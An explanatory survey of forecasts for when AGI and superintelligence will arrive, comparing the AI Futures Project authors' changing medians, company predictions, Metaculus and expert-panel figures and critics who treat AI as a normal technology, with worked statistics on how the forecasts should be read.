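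The forecasts in this record are for different events. The date given in 2020 was for the point after which people could no longer change the outcome, and a 2023 statement was about AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The two earliest medians are guesses, each based on a single probability. So the 40-year drop between 2018 and 2020 is much less certain than the smaller moves that followed.

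In 2021, Lifland's median for AI that transforms the world was 2060. He was discounting early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were likely to favour them. A year later, he moved to 2050 after AI scored higher than he had forecast on MATH and MMLU, two exam-style tests. By January 2024 his median was 2038, and by the middle of that year it was 2035, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. In December 2024 he moved to 2032 because of early results from the group's first model and high scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks.

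Lifland at first discounted the opinions of people in the field and later moved towards them. Either approach can be sensible. But forecasters who influence one another tend to agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent forecasters.

### Why the scenario took place in 2027

The group began its first draft of the scenario in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028. The main reason he gave was Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps between benchmark scores and real engineering, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had also shaped his intuitions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out that April with a timeline a year earlier than its lead author's median.

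They kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". His co-authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The same post suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about one chance in five that events would go at least that fast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave another reason for choosing a single date. He said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one lets people examine specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

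Lifland's own AGI median at publication was 2031. The two methods described earlier gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put that milestone at 2030 to allow for possible errors or omissions in the model, then added a year for AGI.

### The later dates of January 2026, and the newspapers

Both forecasters moved their medians later during 2025. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research reconsidered his forecast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible, and that full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to need a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Kokotajlo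 talked to him, broadly agreed, and moved his median to the end of 2029. In November he said 2030, and the following January he said December 2030. Lifland had meanwhile moved to 2035, based on intermediate results from the new model.

Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years, but also set the old 2027 date beside a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, seven years later. Several newspapers confused the old mode with a new median. They also mistook the date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, when the site used Lifland's inputs by default. The group has since changed the default and concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

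On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's AGI median slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The papers were right that the dates had slipped, and three years was a fair average, but nobody's median had moved from 2027 to 2034.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual progress in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each measure had moved, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule, and put the overall pace at about 0.65.

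| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
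| Largest training run | Growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

The time-horizon pace was only 0.66 when measured against the group's original graph, which contained a mistake. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse guide.

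The newsletter Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. An *AI 2027* author replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but faster research produces superintelligence in the scenario, so the research speed-up was the most important measure. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point, in early 2025.

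At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July, progress looked closer to 75% of the scenario's pace.

Most other forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months.

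### The shortening in April and August 2026

In April Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Besides the faster time-horizon trend, AI Futures Project pointed to sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some respected researchers at AI companies were also standing by their early dates. The group gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected automation later. Still, if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

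The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, but it changed the methods more. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He had lowered this from his model's 70%, mainly to allow for unknown problems. One reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were no closer together than before, although Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. Both men used the same model and data, so their medians differed because they made different judgements about the inputs and about what the model left out.

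### November 2026

On November 5 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead and three co-authors published new forecasts. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, all six expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland wrote on X that his median for the researcher milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

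Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February it had lagged further behind the scenario than any other measure. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the fastest.

They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

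| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend exponentially the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain accelerating growth | Some time in 2027 |
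| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method uses the METR estimate to filter the simulated futures. It keeps only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and takes their median. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May as well moves the date later, because it selects for futures in which the speed-up grows more slowly. The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 is narrow for this kind of question, but most of the methods begin from the same few months of progress at one company, so they are not independent.

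Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, reached a similar view that month, speaking for himself. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he based his argument on mathematics, where he said AI had produced more in October than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

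In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. This is a one-year probability rather than a median. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, which Christiano did not say, the median would fall about 20 months after the forecast, in mid-2028.

His other numbers are for AI taking power, which is a different event. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of them. Another, from the summary introducing *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), is roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The three figures are compatible, since a third times a half is about 17%, and a possible slowdown, or a delay between building such an AI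 and losing control of it, could lower that to 10%.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but not with their size. On thezvi, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This implies a median in 2028. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that even among people who worry about AI taking over, most still thought the extreme risks were a few years away, not a few months.

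The next table collects the main forecasts since April 2025. For the AI Futures Project, "AGI" means TED-AI.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | April 2025 | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Late 2029 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | January 2026 | Early 2032 |
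| Automated Coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | Before November 2026 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | 2028 (implied) |
| AGI | Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 2028 |
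| AGI | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 |
| AGI | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| AGI | Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 |
| AGI | Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 |
| AGI | Lifland | April 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| TED-AI | Six AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | 2027 for some, later for others |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano | November 2026 | None given; one in three within a year |

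None of the AI Futures Project's rows gives a date for superintelligence in its strict sense. In February 2026 Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland about two. If those estimates still hold, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would probably mean superintelligence before 2030.

### What the companies have predicted

Company leaders mostly give dates for AGI, which would be less capable than superintelligence. The foreword to *AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called superintelligence the company's aim, which is not a forecast of when it will arrive.

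Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is close to TED-AI and well short of superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had also said what it expected to happen before then.

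The deadline is now only months away. Even the November forecasts, which have AI taking over AI research some time in 2027, make early 2027 look too soon for AI that capable. But Greenblatt also underestimated the pace of research. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

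### Good updating or a weak method

A forecaster's median should move later as time passes without the predicted event. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2032. If 2028 ends without the event or any other news, half of the remaining 80% falls before the end of 2032. The median therefore moves two years later, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

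Repeated movement in one direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict the next change should have made it already. Lifland's recorded medians fell five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, even though the passing of time alone should have moved them later. A run of real surprises could explain this, but it looks more like Lifland adjusted too slowly. Kokotajlo's medians have moved both earlier and later since the end of 2020, and stayed between 2027 and 2030 until November 2026.

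The November change is harder to judge. An event with a probability below 4% had apparently happened, and that should reduce trust in the model that supplied the probability. Suppose somebody in August was 80% confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong such a speed-up had a 20% chance. Afterwards their confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%.

The filtered forecast of February 2027 nevertheless relies on the same model, and on the few simulated futures to which it had given the lowest probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They did not adopt the February date as their own forecast, which seems right. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and an estimate that uncertain should move a forecast only part of the way toward that date.

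A sharper objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR's report on the automation of AI research contains nothing about how long a Superhuman AI Researcher would need to produce an AI that excels at everything else. People who expect superintelligence late often think this step will be slow, because AI will need data from fields outside AI research. An earlier Superhuman AI Researcher would bring TED-AI forward however long the step takes. But a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on the step being short, and the forecasters have only their model and their judgement to support that. The November evidence therefore supports the change in the researcher date much better than the change in the TED-AI date.

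The benchmarks may mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would suggest. This criticism applies to the new forecasts as well as the old ones, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also relied on scores from well-specified tests.

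Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an old mistake in November, because Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. Todd's scores support this, because forecasters who discounted the companies' statements had usually been too slow. If he is right, the swing was so large because forecasters had moved too little before.

The forecast for 2027 will soon be tested, but only to a limited extent. In *AI #194* Mowshowitz warns against treating an uneventful 2027 as proof that the people who feared otherwise were fools. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of the year and another gives 20%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds should shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of two, because the second gave that outcome 80% and the first gave it 40%. The November forecasts also assume that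 companies and governments won't slow development, so if either does before then, the outcome won't test the forecasts.

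## Forecasters who expect it in the 2030s, the 2040s or later

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports both figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from a conversation he hosted between Erdil and Kokotajlo on November 27. Kokotajlo put the chance of such self-improvement before 2029 above 50%. The two men agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart, and that even Erdil's was high enough for society to need a plan.

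The two forecasts are close enough that events may not settle which is better. By the same calculation as for the 2027 forecasts, if no such AI exists by 2029, the odds should shift towards Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6. If one does, they should shift towards Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5. Erdil also expects notable progress by 2027. He thinks AI will by then be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the main online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

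### Whether better software is enough

Erdil traces the disagreement to what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop described earlier runs on a fixed stock of AI chips and a fixed supply of data not generated by AI. If the loop continues through many factors of ten before running down, ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher estimate.

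This position has some support in the AI Futures Project's own model of December 2025, where growth from better choices of experiments alone slowed at the central values and accelerated in only 38% of simulations. Erdil's probability is lower, but it also has a three-year deadline.

Ramez Naam, the technology writer whose criticism of time-horizon charts came up earlier, tried to measure the loop. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated in September 2026 that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified calculation shows what that means. If each unit of improvement enables the AI to find r further units, the total is

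1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

The loop sustains itself once r reaches 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimated, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later rounds together add only 11–25% to the first improvement. But r could change, and Naam published his estimate before METR's November report on Anthropic. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

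People outside the field are likely to find Erdil's point about data the most intuitive part of his argument. An AI can't learn a trade from examples that nobody has recorded, however clever its designers are. Kokotajlo replies that limitations such as the large amount of data AI needs will disappear quickly once AI does the research. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has some evidence for a similar view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he describes a study he helped to fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which they could do without experts from other fields. An AI that could replace those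 researchers could presumably make the same kinds of improvements.

The study covers pretraining, though, which uses text that already exists in huge quantities. It is much weaker evidence about work that leaves little text behind. Patel's example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics more than video editing because researchers can measure progress in it, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a measure the AI can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

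Erdil also expects Moravec's paradox to slow AI down once companies try to use it as an all-purpose worker. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier to automate than tasks they do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. If it holds for office work, an AI that wins prizes in mathematics may still lack abilities so ordinary that nobody lists them in a job description. Benchmarks would miss these gaps. Naam argues that their designers favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work messy. Erdil therefore doubts that properly extending any present trend would show AI automating everything within two or three years.

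Erdil's own dates have moved much earlier. In 2023 his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years off, or about 2063. An interview Patel recorded later started from a figure of 30 years, for AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or about 2045, and by November 2026 he was saying 2040. These forecasts may not all refer to the same milestone. But if repeated movement in one direction suggests that Lifland adjusted too slowly between 2021 and 2025, it suggests the same about Erdil. Even in 2025, he pointed out that most people would consider his date aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus still thought we might have more than a century.

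### Scott Alexander's quartiles, and why medians don't add

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, has longer timelines than that scenario suggests. His June 2026 post *My AI Opinions* gives quartiles for the arrival of AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and for several gaps that follow it.

| Forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
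|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| From AGI to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| From AGI to superintelligence | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| From AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | None given |

He uses "superintelligence" to mean something like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given its own laboratories and factories. That is a different test from being much better than people at cognitive tasks, so the row about geniuses is probably a better comparison with the forecasts in the previous section.

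It is tempting to add ten years to 2034 and say that Alexander's median for superintelligence is 2044. That would be right if the two waits always went together, so that a middling wait for AGI always led to a middling gap. Suppose instead that they are independent. Divide each forecast into four equally likely parts and pick a typical value from each, say 2027, 2031, 2040 and 2060 for AGI, and 1, 5, 25 and 80 years for the gap. This gives 16 equally likely dates for superintelligence:

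| AGI arrives | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 25 years | Gap of 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2052 | 2107 |
| 2031 | 2032 | 2036 | 2056 | 2111 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2045 | 2065 | 2120 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2065 | 2085 | 2140 |

Only five of the 16 dates fall by 2044, so the chance of superintelligence by then is about 31%, not 50%. Eight fall by 2056 and the next is 2061, which puts the median somewhere between those years. As with the AI Futures Project's milestones, the long tail of slow outcomes makes the sum of the medians too early. (The choice of 80 years for the longest gap makes no difference to the median. Any number above 50 would do.)

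The waits are unlikely to be fully independent, because Alexander expects some of the problems that might delay AGI, such as a chip shortage, to delay what comes after it too. His quartiles therefore imply a median between 2044 and the late 2050s. Yet the scenario he considers most likely has AGI arriving in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. A newspaper could fairly attribute any of these dates to him if it named the statistic. For AI smarter than the top geniuses, adding the medians gives 2038, and treating the waits as independent gives the early 2040s.

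Alexander thinks AI may already be clever enough for most office jobs, but that confusion, a tendency to make things up, and a poor grasp of its own situation hold it back. The trends suggest these weaknesses will fade near the early end of his range. He allows for later dates because progress might be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from, or because AI might need a kind of continuous memory that present methods can't provide. He also expects chips to run short around 2028. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 mostly because he might be wrong about everything.

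He expects a long gap before superintelligence because new technology usually comes out of a great deal of tinkering by people who already use the previous generation. If each generation takes more than a year to spread widely enough for that, no amount of intelligence can produce a century's worth of progress in one year. Alexander counters that people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in a century of the fifth millennium BC, so the pace can clearly change by a very large factor.

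Alexander wrote this before the November forecasts. He said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly because he couldn't quite follow the argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow research. Lifland has since moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier by about three years. If Alexander still defers to him, the June quartiles are probably out of date.

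### What groups of forecasters expect

An individual's median can reflect that person's blind spots, so group forecasts are also useful. Groups' dates differ even more than individuals' do, and much of the difference comes from the questions they were asked.

Metaculus has two AGI questions. The easier one, for "weakly general" AI, requires an AI to pass a Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) and some exam-style tests, and to play an old video game. The harder one, according to Longterm Wiki, requires a much more difficult Turing test, high scores on the MMLU exams and a set of programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari. In the second half of 2026, before METR's November report, about 1,800 forecasters had a median of September 2027 for weakly general AI, and about 1,900 had a median of November 2030 for the harder question. The 357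 who forecast the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence had a median of 28 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months.

Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. Superintelligence should not come first, because it is the harder achievement under the Metaculus definitions. Part of the explanation is the same as for Alexander's figures. Taking 16 combinations from the Metaculus quartiles gives a median of about 2032 for superintelligence. The rest of the discrepancy may be because different people answered the questions.

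In February 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of October 2027, almost the same as in 2026. Over the same period, the median for general AI moved from July 2032 to November 2030, and the expected gap between general AI and superintelligence shrank from 42 months to 28. So these forecasters hardly changed their minds about when weakly general AI would arrive, but they came to expect general AI and superintelligence to follow more quickly.

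Experts recruited for a panel give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the organizers asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought this 80% likely. Assuming it happens, experts gave a median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

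News reports could easily present 2050 as the experts' median for AGI, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is then in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions instead of each person's own pair.)

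The definition is also demanding. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The date therefore depends on the last occupation to meet this threshold, and an AI could transform the economy years earlier. If ten difficult occupations each had a 90% chance of meeting the threshold by 2040, independently of one another, the chance that all ten had met it would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

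The panel's shorter-range forecasts give some reason to think that its members underestimate the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen by most of what the experts expected in eight months. The experts' median year for a time horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so even if AI reached eight hours at the very start of 2030, each doubling would take about 18 months, compared with an average of about seven months since 2019.

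The experts' poor forecasts of time horizons don't prove that they are wrong about AGI. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work could consistently expect fast progress on METR's tasks and a late AGI. But the experts expected slow progress on the benchmark too.

They still expected AI to matter a good deal before then. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, they gave AI on average a 35% chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance of ranking with agriculture or higher. Among the 264 people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

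### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest survey is now three years old. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their forecasts, mentioned earlier, were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A smaller survey with the same questions a year before had given 2060 and 2164. The 48-year change for occupations is hard to explain by any discovery made in 2023, and its size suggests that many respondents had no settled view on the subject.

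The organizers told respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of what society chose to adopt. If respondents did so, a preference for human priests can't explain the 69 years between the two medians. The order of the questions may be a better explanation. Before asking about all occupations, the organizers asked about several particular jobs and had each respondent name one that would be among the last to be automated. They didn't do this before the question about tasks. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs.

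For both questions, the organizers asked some respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the probability in given years. The two forms should produce the same curve, but people given fixed years tend to make later forecasts. Respondents asked about "in 20 years" may feel that a low probability is the cautious answer, while those asked for the 50% year have to name a date.

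Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the answers by combining the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast of full automation and taking the median of the respondents' individual curves. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, which journalists and campaigners have often quoted. But it still averages two contradictory answers, so many of the respondents might not recognize the resulting date as theirs.

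The main group forecasts, with what each group was forecasting, are:

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
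| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

None of these events is superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who forecast AI in their spare time may well be those who expect the most from it. An expert panel avoids some of this selection bias, but its members may have spent only a few minutes on the question. As Todd's scores showed, experts and superforecasters have both underestimated AI in recent years, so their dates may be somewhat too late, though nobody knows by how much.

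### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually as people found uses for them and reorganized their work. On this view, it is misleading to imagine AI as a separate species that will one day surpass ours.

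The argument is about how technology spreads, so the quality of new models neither confirms nor refutes it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the argument.

In 2026 Narayanan applied the argument to AI research itself, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research it had automated. He thinks people too easily assume that handing AI a task means automating it, that automating tasks means automating the whole process, that this will speed up progress, and that faster progress will lead to an intelligence explosion, when each step can fail. He cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship new versions only moderately faster, it isn't clear that users are better off, and the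 companies still need engineers. He expects the same in research. People can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify, but they will still have to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

Narayanan adds that individual scientists have been getting more productive for decades, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everybody consults similar models and arrives at similar ideas. Companies might not notice for some time, because they can see immediately that their staff are producing more but can tell only in retrospect whether a field has advanced. He doesn't base his argument on AI's current weaknesses at research, such as poor judgement, because he accepts that AI may soon overcome them.

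The software precedent is good evidence, and forecasters who extrapolate from the share of code that AI writes should take it seriously. But although a human bottleneck limits how fast research can go, that limit may be well above today's pace. If people kept 20% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go five times as fast, and if they kept 5%, 20 times as fast. Research will stay near its present pace only if the work between the tasks is a large share of the whole and remains so. Narayanan would like some of that work to remain because it gives people a chance to oversee what AI is doing.

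In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years for AI that could sustain itself without people. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. Lee has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and in his experience physical technologies take longer than anybody expects because they need capital and many practical problems have to be solved one at a time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took the other side, thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's forecast is compatible with a much earlier date for superintelligence, because an AI could surpass every scientist while still depending on people to build its power stations.

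The AI Futures Project replies that a normal technology can't improve itself. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any present estimate of what AI can't do irrelevant. This mostly restates the original disagreement, because someone who doubts the loop, as Erdil largely does for the next few years, has no reason to give up the comparison with electricity.

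Astral Codex Ten answers more specifically that AI can help to spread itself. Companies that wanted computers had to hire technicians, buy specialist software and retrain their staff, and personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AGI could do the technicians' work itself, starting to connect to a company's systems the day after the company signs a contract, and it could also plan how to train employees. Even so, Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take ten years after AGI arrives to do half of knowledge work. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a long delay, though he notes that it delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

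Ten years is longer than the four he allows for AI to get from AGI to beyond the top geniuses. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the best human minds before ordinary offices have finished adopting earlier AI. Slow adoption would delay superintelligence only if developers needed something that comes from wide use, such as revenue to buy chips, records of how people do their jobs, or factories that AI can run. They do need revenue now, so a forecaster who expects customers to hesitate has a reason to give a later date. But a company that already has enough chips to automate its own research may not have to wait for wider adoption.

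## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

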